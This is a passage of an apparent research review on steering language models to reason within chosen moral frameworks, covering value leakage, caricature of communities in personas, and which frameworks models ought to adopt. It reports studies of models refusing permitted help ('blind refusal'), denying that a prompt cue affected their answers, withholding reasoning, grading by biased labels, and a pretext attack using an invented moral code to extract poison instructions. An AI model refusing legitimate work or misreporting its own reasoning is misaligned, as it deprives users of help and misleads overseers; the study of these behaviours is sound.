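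Models in CLASH were significantly less accurate when asked to answer in the first person than when asked about Character A, so "What would a Kantian conclude?" may work better than "You are a Kantian. What do you conclude?" The first person worked better, however, for steering models towards safety over self-esteem. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because training already emphasises safety, so the request and the model's default would both favour it.

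### Duties and consequences in Philosophy Bench

Philosophy Bench, a May 2026 benchmark by Benedict Brady, tests whether models will carry out ethically doubtful tasks. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, its 100 scenarios include a sales executive who demands confidential customer data and a doctor who wants to bypass the protocol to enrol a minor in a cancer study. Three models grade the responses by majority vote.

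By default, Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would violate a deontological principle, whereas Grok 4.2 carried out many requests that other models refused. Brady also used the system prompt to tell models to reason as deontologists or as consequentialists. The deontological instruction made them much more sceptical of arguments from good consequences, while the consequentialist instruction made them less sceptical, but by a smaller amount.

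Opus 4.7's compliance rate could fall by at most 24 points but rise by 76, so a lack of room to increase compliance can't explain a weaker effect from the consequentialist instruction. A more plausible explanation is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the deontological instruction reinforces that training while the consequentialist one opposes it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted more than any other model. But its refusal rate rose under either kind of moral instruction, so part of the shift came from the mention of ethics rather than from the particular theory. Xu and Sun found a similar general effect when they steered models' internal activations. Philosophy Bench would measure faithfulness to a framework better if it also scored whether each refusal followed from the requested theory, since a consequentialist might well refuse to leak customer data because of the harm.

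### Playing a character

Role-play studies test whether a model can take on a character's whole outlook. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) gave 15 models a standard moral questionnaire while they played each of 100 characters. It measured how much the average ratings differed between characters and how consistent the ratings were when a question was repeated. Models differed little on the first measure, but Claude models were about 30 times as consistent as the DeepSeek, Grok and Llama models. The two measures were unrelated, so a model that answers consistently isn't necessarily stuck on its default. However, the study has no correct answers for the characters, so it can't show whether the ratings fit them.

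Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, found a default that persisted through role-play. They chose 131 Reddit disputes that had evenly divided human judges, and asked four models whether the storyteller or the other party was more to blame. Each model played 500 characters with different ages, nationalities, politics and personalities. For every model except Qwen3, all groups of characters blamed the storyteller more on average, as the model did without a character. Authoritarian-right characters did so the most and libertarian-left characters the least.

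The characters changed the amount of blame but not its direction, as one would expect if the model added a default to every answer. The evidence is indirect, because nobody knows how real people matching each description would judge these disputes. GPT-4o's default was also small, with an average score of 2.86 on a five-point scale where 3 is neutral.

Models also play moral characters more faithfully than immoral ones. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 800 fictional characters, from moral paragons such as Jean Valjean to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. An LLM judge deducted points for behaviour that didn't fit the character. Average scores fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Models often replaced scheming with plain aggression.

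Egoists, who put themselves first without necessarily wishing anyone harm, accounted for most of the fall. This matters for users who want egoist or contractarian reasoning, since both theories start from self-interest. The same problem may contribute to the low scores for contractarianism on *MoReBench*, though stricter rubrics could also explain them.

### Mixing frameworks within one chain of reasoning

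*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) examines which ethical theories models use when nobody requests one. GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B judged 1,200 scenarios in four steps, and another model scored each step by dividing 100 points among five theories. The leading theory changed in 55–58% of transitions between steps and stayed the same throughout in only 16–18% of reasoning chains.

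These figures exaggerate how much the models switched between theories. The leading theory in a step most often got only about 35 of the 100 points, so a modest change in emphasis could put another theory ahead. It is more accurate to say the models blended theories at every step. That is reasonable when a user wants general advice, but a model that still blends them when asked to use one theory will bring in considerations from the others.

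In a smaller experiment with six OpenAI models, Huang and colleagues told the models to use a single moral theory. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 53.4%, and they concluded that the restriction was counterproductive. But the answer keys record ordinary moral judgments, not each theory's verdicts. A model that faithfully applied contractarianism should disagree with ordinary judgments where the two differ, and would score lower on this test as a result. The experiment shows that blending theories helps a model match common opinion, but not that sticking to a requested theory makes its reasoning worse.

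### Where leakage comes from

Pretraining is one possible source, because a model will reason less well from an outlook that its training texts rarely explain. Costa and colleagues attribute the differences between characters' ratings mainly to pretraining, because these differences didn't depend significantly on which company built the model. But they tested only 15 models from six families, so they could easily have missed an effect of the company.

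Later training often makes models less steerable, so pretraining can't be the whole explanation. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on tasks that required adapting to information in the prompt, such as predicting a person's next survey answer from earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. It tended to help on tests of general knowledge and ability, so the tuned models hadn't simply become worse at using examples.

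The standard mathematics of preference training shows how a small preference can become a strong default. If *r* is an answer's reward and β controls how strongly training pursues reward, the ideal result of training is

new probability ∝ original probability × *e*^(β*r*)

Suppose a pretrained model is equally likely to recommend telling the patient her diagnosis or hiding it, and the reward model scores telling her 0.1 higher. With β = 10, the odds that it recommends telling her become *e*¹, or about 2.7 to 1. With β = 50, they become *e*⁵, or about 148 to 1. The formula describes the default, but Dierking and colleagues found that a larger β also made the model harder to steer away from it. Their experiment is the best evidence that preference training can cause leakage, because they changed only the training. But they trained on one side of a single disagreement, which is much more extreme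 than what developers do in practice.

The evidence that safety training causes this leakage is weaker. The falling scores for egoists and villains and the asymmetry in Philosophy Bench are both consistent with this explanation, but neither study varied the training. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) compared successive versions of OLMo 3 7B. Activation steering became less effective in the branch trained for chat and safety (its score fell from 1.8 to 0.3) but more effective in the branch trained for reasoning (4.2 to 6.4). The branches differ in more than their safety data, and the scores are low throughout. Some of the resistance that safety training creates is intended, because a model should decline to adopt some frameworks.

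### What reduces leakage

Dierking and colleagues' recognition test also suggests a way to make models steerable again. They took the most heavily trained Llama models, which could hardly be steered, and briefly trained them to identify which answer matched each side. Both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, and the models mostly kept their defaults. The quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had suppressed the models' knowledge of the opposing side without erasing it. However, the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other requests. The equivalent exercise for moral theories would be to show a model two answers and ask which one a Kantian would give.

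Sorensen and colleagues' Spectrum Tuning method trains a pretrained model on data from many people and sources, with several examples from the same source in each prompt. On new multiple-choice tasks, the tuned models were as accurate as the pretrained ones in 10 of 15 comparisons, better in 3 and worse in 2. Spectrum Tuning therefore mostly avoids the loss of accuracy that instruction tuning causes. The tasks involved imitating people and data sources, so the results don't show whether the method helps a model argue from a theory.

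Dierking and colleagues also propose stance-distribution matching, which penalises a model during training when the mix of positions in its answers differs from a target the developer sets. In early tests, this moved the model's default mix closer to the target. They haven't yet tested whether it makes the model easier to steer.

Developers should test for leakage again after any further fine-tuning. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) trained four models on insecure code and repeated the role-play questionnaire. The models' answers became more extreme and, on average, 75% less consistent. Even training on secure code made them 60% less consistent, although most of the changed ratings moved by only one point.

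Putting examples in the prompt takes fewer resources. When Blandfort and colleagues enabled the models' reasoning, three examples of the desired choice influenced the models much more on two of the three benchmarks, while appeals to emotion and to the user's preference influenced them less. The examples showed only choices, so they might improve a model's verdicts without making it argue from the framework.

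Asking a model whether its own values affected its answer is an unreliable check. Some of Blandfort and colleagues' cues backfired, pushing the model towards the opposite option. In 78% of these cases the model identified the cue when asked but denied that it had made any difference. Telling a model to be impartial has mixed results. Betley and colleagues had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names. Both agents gave higher marks to answers attributed to more capable models. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

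## Caricature and flattening of communities

Leakage pulls an answer back towards the model's default values. A model can also err the other way and make a group sound more distinctive, or more united, than it is. Suppose a user asks how a Catholic nurse would feel about a patient who wants the contraceptive pill. The answer can misrepresent Catholic nurses in three ways:

- Caricature exaggerates the features by which people recognise a group. The nurse mentions sin and the pope in every sentence.
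- Flattening erases disagreement inside the group. However many times the user asks, the nurse opposes the pill, although most American Catholics want the church to allow it.
- An outsider's description shows the group as other people see it. The nurse talks about what her religion won't let her do, where a real one might talk about her conscience or her marriage.

### Measuring caricature in free text

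Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, developed an early way to detect caricature in text that a model writes freely. Their method needs three sets of text from the same model. To test GPT-4's portrayal of a nonbinary person discussing computers, for example, they would compare:

- target texts, in which a nonbinary person comments on computers
- topic-only texts, in which "a person" comments on computers
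- persona-only texts, in which a nonbinary person comments and the prompt gives no topic

First, they train a classifier to distinguish the target texts from the topic-only texts, and test it on held-out examples. If the classifier can't distinguish the two, the persona has made no difference and there is no caricature.

Next, they find the words that distinguish the persona-only texts from the topic-only texts. They represent each word as a list of numbers, average the lists on each side, and subtract the topic average from the persona average. The result is a direction that runs from the topic towards the persona's stock features. If *c* is the average cosine similarity between a set of texts and this direction, then

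exaggeration = [*c*(target) − *c*(topic-only)] / [*c*(persona-only) − *c*(topic-only)]

A score of 0 means that the target texts stick to the topic as closely as the topic-only texts do. A score of 1 means that the persona dominates them as much as it dominates the persona-only texts. If the three similarities are 0.1 for the target, −0.2 for topic-only and 0.3 for persona-only, the score is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

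Cheng and colleagues prompted GPT-4 with 15 personas and generated 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic. In simulated forum posts, GPT-4 exaggerated nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas the most, and men and women the least. When asked about computers as the nonbinary persona, it wrote about identity and activism. Broad, uncontroversial topics produced the most exaggeration, and "Philosophy and Religion" was among the five topics with the most. Narrower topics produced less. For example, a post about overcoming a fear of driving was less exaggerated than one about cars.

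The method can miss stereotypes. When GPT-4 simulated a woman and could choose the topic, it wrote praise for a new vacuum cleaner, yet the woman persona had low exaggeration scores. The method also compares the model's outputs only with each other, so if members of a group really do discuss a subject in their own way, an accurate portrayal will score as exaggerated. This matters for moral frameworks because a Kantian's comment on health care should lean towards Kantian ideas.

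### Comparing models with members and outsiders

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson supplied the missing human comparison in *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They recruited 3,200 people and studied 16 American identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as members of a group they belonged to, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The 2023 versions of Llama 2 7B, an uncensored Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same questions, with 100 answers per identity.

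The team used six measures to test whether a model's answers were closer to those of group members or to outsiders' imitations of them. When the question was what it is like to be a member of the group in America today, applying these measures to four models gave 24 comparisons per identity. The answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. The effect disappeared on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

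Wang and colleagues think this happens because people rarely state their identity when they write online, so text that names a group is often written by someone outside it. None of the 16 identities was religious, and believers write a great deal as believers, for instance in sermons and devotional forums. I expect the problem to be milder for large religions with much writing of their own, and worse for small ones known mainly through other people's accounts.

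The models' answers were also less varied than the members' on nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of five possible positions. Their non-binary personas often complained that people ignored their pronouns, while one real participant explained that he uses both "he" and "they". Preference training probably accounts for much of the flattening in the GPT models, because it can turn a small preference into a strong default. Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to the standard training objective, which they say rewards the likeliest text, but that can't be the full explanation because a model minimises this objective by matching the true mix of answers. If 70% of a group's texts support a policy, the best prediction is 70% support.

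The researchers tried three remedies:

- Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought answers closer to those of Black participants. It worked less well for White personas.
- Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, didn't restore human variety. At 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense and still fell short on three of the four measures.
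- For users who just want a wide range of answers, personas built from hobbies or personality types worked at least as well as demographic ones.

### Portrayals in newer models

More recent models still put identity first. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 756 self-descriptions from 126 Americans and compared them with 1,512 personas written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. The models favoured words such as "heritage", "resilience" and "abuela". People of every race wrote about work, family and what they like, whereas race remained the main theme of the models' texts even when the prompt also gave an age, a job and a relationship status. The tone was flattering, with an average positivity of 0.81 for Hispanic personas against 0.48 for Hispanic participants, so a filter for hostile language would miss this. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*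 (2025) likewise found more stock vocabulary and less variety in nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas.

AI portrayals of religion used to be openly hostile. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which 66% of GPT-3's completions about Muslims mentioned violence, compared with 5–15% for other religions. Later studies describe distortions that are harder to notice. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) asked GPT-4 for stories about rituals in four Indian states. The General Castes (those outside the official disadvantaged categories) appeared in its birth stories at rates 34 to 54 percentage points above their share of the population. Any single story could be accurate about the ritual, but the set largely left out the other castes who perform it.

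Omission can also give a false picture of what religion is for. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the AllFaith Benchmark, found that models mention religion more readily on death or the meaning of life than on grief, marriage and addiction, where many believers rely on it most. The team surveyed 1,125 Americans about 343 questions and kept the 150 on which the models fell furthest short of expectations. This selection partly explains the size of the overall gap, but the contrast between kinds of question is still informative.

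### How erasing disagreement exaggerates differences

Flattening the disagreement within communities can caricature them by exaggerating the differences between them. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and 60% of people in one support a policy, compared with 40% in the other. If a model gives each simulated person their country's most common answer, support becomes 100% and 0%. This removes the disagreement within each country and widens the gap between them from 20 percentage points to 100. Nationality explains 4% of the variation in opinion among the real people, but all of it in the simulation.

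Language models can exaggerate how strongly people's political views predict their other attitudes. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% and up to 67%. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) found that models also exaggerate the positions of American parties, and do so more than people who guess those positions.

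Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, turned this into a single number. They measure how far each country's distribution of answers lies from the average of all the countries, and then calculate

preservation = average distance among simulated people / average distance among real people

The model exaggerates the differences between countries when preservation is above 100% and shrinks them when it is below. Chae and colleagues call this shrinking "flattening", but they mean the loss of differences between groups rather than within one. They tested four models on a values survey and a personality test, with 300 simulated people per country. When the prompt gave only a country, preservation was 184–501%. All 300 people from a country had the same description, so they probably gave much the same answers, as in the example above. When the prompt added many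 personal attributes, preservation fell to 14–59%.

The detailed personas nevertheless came closest to the real answers in six of the eight combinations of model and survey, on a standard measure of fit. This happened because real differences between countries are small compared with the models' errors. Giving every country the same average answers would produce an error only 9.3% as large as a typical model's on the values survey, and 2.3% as large on the personality test. A developer who chose prompts by fit alone could lose most of the differences between countries without noticing. The detailed personas were at a disadvantage, though, because their attributes came from a fixed list that was the same for every country. The measure of differences between countries also doesn't account for direction, so it could stay at 100% if a model swapped two countries' opinions.

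Matching each answer separately also doesn't show that a model has captured an outlook. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), Williams, Weeber and colleagues tested whether answers that are correlated among real groups are also correlated in a model's responses. For example, people who value respect for authority might also value family. A model fine-tuned on groups' own Reddit posts matched individual answers better than persona prompts did, but was slightly worse at matching these correlations. Neither method came close to the correlations found among people. A religious outlook consists largely of such connections, so a model could get a community's position right on ten issues and still be unable to predict its position on another.

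### Whether cultural tests measure anything stable

All these comparisons assume that a model gives roughly the same answers when the question format changes. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested that assumption on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the same survey, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

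In another experiment, GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries above lives in others when it had to state a preference. Given a neutral option, it chose that option every time.

Khan and colleagues also prompted the models to answer as people from 15 countries. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from each other. Prompts optimised with real examples reduced this ratio to 1.94. Part of the gap may come from comparing a model's single choices with national averages, which lie closer to the middle of the scale, so one real Nigerian might also look far from the Nigerian average. The researchers don't conclude that such tests are fundamentally invalid, and recommend that testers register their methods in advance.

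Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, examined a widely used map that places countries by their answers to ten value questions. For each of 12 models and each question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between prompt wordings) / variation between models

In 49 of 117 cases (42%), the ratio was above 1. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other. The ratio can also be high because the models resemble each other, which is a finding about the models rather than a fault in the test. Despite this variation, every model that could be placed fell in the half of the map that emphasises self-expression, where Western countries cluster.

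It is fairly safe to claim that models lean Western, but a claim that one model portrays Indonesians slightly better than another is safe only if the difference is larger than the effect of rewording the questions.

### A devout answer reduced to scripture

Framework faithfulness doesn't protect a community from caricature, because an answer can state a doctrine correctly and still misrepresent the people who hold it. Take the patient whose family wants the doctor to hide her terminal diagnosis. A user asks how the patient's daughter, a devout Baptist, would reply if the doctor asked her what to do. Here is an invented reply:

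"Thou shalt not bear false witness. The truth shall make you free. God's plan is perfect, so tell her and pray."

The quotations are accurate, and few Baptists would object to the doctrine. But the daughter never mentions her mother. Nor does she explain why the commandment requires the doctor to announce the diagnosis, when asking her mother how much she wants to know would involve no lie either. The verse about truth concerns the teaching of Jesus, as a regular churchgoer would probably notice. Now compare another invented reply:

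"I couldn't lie to Mum and then pray with her. But she likes to hear hard things slowly. Could you ask her how much she wants to know, with our pastor in the room? My brother thinks we should wait until after the baptism, and his faith is as strong as mine."

Her faith shapes what she will and won't do, and the reader learns that another believer disagrees. Yet the first reply would probably score higher on many tests, because a judge looking for signs of Christianity would find one in every sentence. The judge that Skytland and colleagues used similarly preferred an answer citing Ephesians. On the *CoMPosT* measure, such a concentration of signs would count as exaggeration.

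Stronger steering can raise a model's scores while worsening its portrayal of a community. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), stronger steering made the target trait more evident but the text less coherent. It also made the outputs more alike in seven of eight combinations of model and trait. The traits included toxicity and sycophancy, not religions, but a developer who turned up a "Baptist" vector until the judge's scores were high enough would run the same risk.

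Removing every quotation would also be a mistake, since some devout people quote scripture, and a student who asks for the biblical case against lying needs the verses. Whether to quote depends on the user's question. Stock phrases are a fault when they replace the speaker's reasoning.

### Sampling, sub-traditions and review by members

A developer can ask for several voices instead of one, such as five Baptist daughters who don't all agree. This makes disagreement visible, but the voices come from the same model, so they can share its stereotypes and may not appear in realistic proportions. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, asking GPT-4 for more diverse stories gave inconsistent results. For Tamil Nadu, one such prompt reduced the overrepresentation of General Castes but made some disadvantaged castes appear even less often. Developers can correct the proportions where survey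 data exists.

Cheng and colleagues recommend more specific topics and more rounded personas. Evidence supports the first suggestion, and a case like the diagnosis is already specific. The second has done less well. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from an American election survey and let them interact on a simulated social network. Adding non-political interests didn't make the network less polarised. It did become less polarised when they deleted a few lines about which party each person supported, how they voted and whom they loved or hated, even though the personas kept their ideology. The researchers suggest this may be because a survey records where people stand but not how much they care, and a model treats each line of a persona as an instruction that always applies. If so, a model would treat "You are a devout Baptist"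 as an instruction to be devout in every sentence. A better description would add when the person's faith affects their decisions and when it doesn't.

Naming the sub-tradition helps a model get the doctrine right, but it is less clear that it reduces caricature. A narrower label can have its own stereotype, and the training data may include less writing by the people it describes. None of these studies compares a broad religious label with a narrow one, although the test would be easy to run.

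Review by members is the most direct of the three checks, and the only one that could reveal when a model is giving an outsider's description of the community. In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), models played Bangladeshis of different religions, genders and political affiliations. All the models did much worse than real people on culturally specific questions, and raters preferred the human answers in every category. Developers could borrow Wang and colleagues' design and ask members to rate unlabeled answers from the model, from other members and from outsiders imitating members. The portrayal has failed if members rate the model's answers no higher than the outsiders'.

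The choice of reviewers matters here, as it does for doctrine. A panel drawn from one side of a dispute may approve a flattened portrait because it matches the panel's own view, so the panel also needs people who disagree with that view. Reviewers should read twenty answers together, because they can't see flattening in a single answer.

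## Which frameworks a model should agree to adopt

Sorensen and colleagues, who defined steerable pluralism, wanted models that can follow many perspectives "within an acceptable range". They didn't specify the range, and they admitted that any selection might be subjective or arbitrary. Developers have to specify one, because some users will request frameworks that nearly everyone finds repugnant, and many more will request frameworks that most people merely disagree with.

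### Explaining, reasoning, advising and acting

Whether a model should agree to adopt a moral framework depends partly on what the user wants it to do with the framework. One example is the Nazi doctrine that disabled people were a burden on the nation and that doctors should kill them.

- A history student asks how the doctors who took part justified the killings. The model can explain the doctrine from outside, and a refusal would only make the history harder to understand.
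- A novelist asks for one of those doctors' thoughts as he signs a patient's transfer order. Here the model has to reason within the doctrine. A scene tied to one character in 1940 carries little risk, but a general essay in the same voice could serve as propaganda.
- A man asks what the doctrine requires him to do about his disabled neighbour. The reasoning is now advice, and the neighbour could suffer if he takes it.
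- A hospital administrator tells an AI agent to rank patients for treatment by the doctrine. The agent would do the harm itself, with nobody to stop and reconsider.

Banning the doctrine would rightly block the advice and the ranking, but it would also block the student. Letting users request any framework would help both the student and the person who wants to attack the neighbour.

The distinction between advising and acting matters for respectable theories too. When act utilitarianism favours hiding a patient's terminal diagnosis, a doctor who reads that answer can reject it, but an agent that follows the theory when writing the hospital's messages would deceive the patient, who never chose utilitarianism. Snoswell and colleagues also separate moral advisors, which support a person's decision, from agents that act in the person's place, although they want both to be steerable.

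### Letting users choose freely

The argument for very few limits starts from the user's autonomy, and Rao and colleagues' user-supplied policies fit it well. Sorensen and colleagues add that a model tied too tightly to one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it. On its own role, OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a model that judged instructions by its own view of the good would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

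The argument from autonomy is strongest when the person who chooses the framework also bears the consequences. Suppose an adult Jehovah's Witness asks what her religion implies about a blood transfusion that her surgeon recommends. Most people would accept the transfusion, but the decision and the risk are hers. If she asks about a transfusion for her young child, the person at risk hasn't chosen the religion. The same objection applies to the man with the disabled neighbour, because the man's autonomy gives him no authority over anyone else.

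A user can also choose a framework as a pretext for a harmful request. Someone who can't get instructions for making a poison might define a moral code in which poisoning is a duty, then ask what the code requires. Defenders of free choice can reply that a model should refuse to give such instructions under any framework. That answers the objection, but they are then conceding that steering needs limits, and the dispute becomes about what the model may write.

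### Reasonable steerability

Snoswell and colleagues propose "reasonable steerability", defined as steerability within commonsense bounds. The idea comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that reasonable people in a free society will go on disagreeing about morality. A model should therefore let its users or their community steer it, as long as its verdicts stay within the range of reasonable disagreement. It should also justify its verdicts adequately, treat similar cases alike, and make only reasonable mistakes.

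Snoswell and colleagues acknowledge that Rawls used "reasonable" more restrictively and applied it specifically to politics. The difference matters for religious minorities. For Rawls, reasonable people offer others fair terms of cooperation and don't use state power to impose their whole outlook. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood but doesn't want to ban transfusions can easily pass that test. She might fail a test of common sense, because most people find her refusal hard to understand. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes a reasonable answer as well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range. A small religion has good reason to worry about the requirement of social acceptability.

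But Rawls's own test might exclude a believer who wants the law to enforce his church's sexual ethics. Such views are part of ordinary politics in many countries, and a student may well need to understand the reasoning behind them.

Snoswell and colleagues could reply that they mean to exclude only clearly unreasonable verdicts, which would leave most conservative religious views inside the bounds. Nobody knows whether a model would apply the bounds so generously. In their survey, they count ten papers that evaluate whether verdicts are reasonable, yet they describe this part of the problem as "still untouched".

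Another difficulty is that these bounds apply to verdicts. In a standard objection to act utilitarianism, a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Many utilitarians dispute the calculation, but in the simplest version of the case the killing is right under their theory. A model confined to common sense would have to soften that verdict or decline to give it, which would be leakage by design. A student who asked about the case would not learn why it is famous. Bounds on verdicts make much more sense for an agent that controls a hospital's operating schedule than for a model explaining a theory.

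### Limits on outputs and limits on frameworks

Developers can instead prohibit certain outputs whichever framework the user chooses. A model would then refuse to write bomb-making instructions for a Kantian, a Catholic or a fascist, without having to decide whose morality is acceptable. People who disagree about morality also disagree about what counts as harm, but nearly all of them could agree on a short list of severe harms.

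Content filters can miss dangerous advice, because advice can be dangerous without containing any dangerous information. Suppose a woman whose husband hits her asks what Catholic teaching on marriage implies she should do. An answer telling her to stay and be patient might pass every filter for weapons, fraud and abuse. It would also misrepresent the Church, because canon law allows a spouse to leave if the other puts her in serious danger. A more faithful answer would help here, but faithfulness can't help when the framework itself recommends the harm.

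A developer could deal with that problem by limiting the frameworks themselves, for example by publishing a list of doctrines its models won't adopt, which people could inspect and dispute. But a user could get around the list by typing in a doctrine's premises without naming it, and a ban on "hateful" perspectives could exclude conservative teaching about sex and marriage that many believers hold without wishing anyone harm. If the people who compile the list have similar backgrounds and politics, they may not notice what they have excluded.

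A better criterion is what a doctrine tells its adherents to do to other people. This separates a rule that believers may not marry someone of the same sex from a call to attack gay couples. Members of the affected religions could also review the list before a developer adopts it. Some cases would still be hard, such as a parent's refusal of treatment for a child. No one seems to have published a test of how any of these limits affects requests from religious minorities.

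A developer can combine these limits by applying restrictions on severely harmful outputs to every request, and restrictions on frameworks only to agents and to advice that puts other people at risk. Explaining a framework and reasoning within it then need few restrictions beyond those on outputs.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

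In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new versions of the spec and explains that users can explicitly override "user"-level principles, while only OpenAI can issue "root" instructions. This has hardly changed from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which already separated root-level rules from defaults that users and developers can override. A request to answer as a Kantian should therefore succeed unless it conflicts with a root-level rule or a developer's restriction.

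The new Spec warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants, "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out something the user has overlooked, but the user decides. For the Jehovah's Witness, it could mention surgical techniques that reduce blood loss, but it shouldn't quietly replace her religion's answer with a secular one.

Another rule affects role-play by agents. Unless explicitly told otherwise, "GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real", even if the task is described as a simulation. An agent merely told that it was playing a Nazi hospital administrator would have to assume that real patients might suffer. Mowshowitz objects that the rule mentions only side effects, when direct effects matter at least as much. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI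 admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it uses to train Claude. Companies that build on Claude can give it a persona and change many of its defaults, but a few hard constraints apply whatever anyone requests. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, so Claude isn't lying when it argues a side or plays a role that the user has set up. It also isn't lying when it answers within a framework, such as when it explains what a religious teaching means to believers, as long as the context makes clear that the answer presumes that framework. Anthropic's term for speaking as a devil's advocate or a character is "performative assertions" (Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*).

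When Claude declines, it should do so as a "transparent conscientious objector", a phrase Mowshowitz discusses in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but it has to be open about not helping, and it shouldn't pass off a deliberately worse answer as its best. So if Claude won't argue from a framework, it should tell the user instead of writing a weak version of the argument.

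### What models do in practice

Two experiments in 2026 tested how models respond when a request goes against their trained values. Neither included a request for a named moral framework, so the evidence is indirect.

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) used a language model to write 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, landlords and faith groups. Some rules were sound. Others were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, were unfairly applied, or deserved an exception in the user's case. The study tested 18 model configurations from seven families on these requests and used GPT-5.4 to classify the replies.

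The models gave usable help with 24.6% of requests to evade an indefensible rule and 4.2% of requests to evade a sound one. They refused or deflected the other 75.4% of requests about indefensible rules, often after discussing what was wrong with the rule. Pattison and colleagues call this blind refusal, because the model declines whether or not the rule is defensible. Grok-4 helped evade 58.0% of the indefensible rules but also 33.5% of the sound ones, so it was more permissive but not much better at telling them apart. The GPT-5.4 models helped evade only 7.7–10.8% of the indefensible rules, and letting them reason first made no difference.

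The headline refusal rate probably overstates the problem. Lazar writes that the team made sure helping would cause no harm, but the paper's filter flagged 57.4% of the indefensible-rule cases as requiring potentially dangerous knowledge. Models still refused in 59.6% of the remaining cases, which is the fairer number. Even that figure counts replies that suggest a formal complaint instead of evasion as refusals, though some users would welcome the suggestion. The reported share of replies that discussed a rule's defects, 57.5%, is also probably too high, since human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 counted replies as doing so too readily.

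Lazar thinks OpenAI's Model Spec probably explains the GPT results, because in his view it tells models to be "toadies". The experiment can't show this, because the companies' training differs in many ways, the researchers didn't vary any of it, and the models they tested came out before the October revision.

Blind refusal would hinder anyone applying a theory of civil disobedience. Suppose a user asks what Martin Luther King's account of unjust laws implies about an order that stops her feeding homeless people in a park. A model might explain King's account well and then refuse to apply it. Researchers could measure this by adding a named framework to the existing requests and checking whether the refusal rate changes.

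*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) tested six models on 100 tasks of each of three kinds. In the first, the prompt pushed the model to reveal the reasoning behind its answer. In the second, it told the model to leave values out of its reasoning. In the third, it pressed the model to adopt a slanted or unkind framing in an ordinary situation. The models judged one another's replies without knowing which model wrote them. The table shows the number of tasks out of 100.

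| Model | Withheld its reasoning when asked for it | Objected to leaving values out, but complied | Refused to leave values out | Refused the framing and offered an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 17 | 8 | 91 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 5 | 16 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 1 | 23 |
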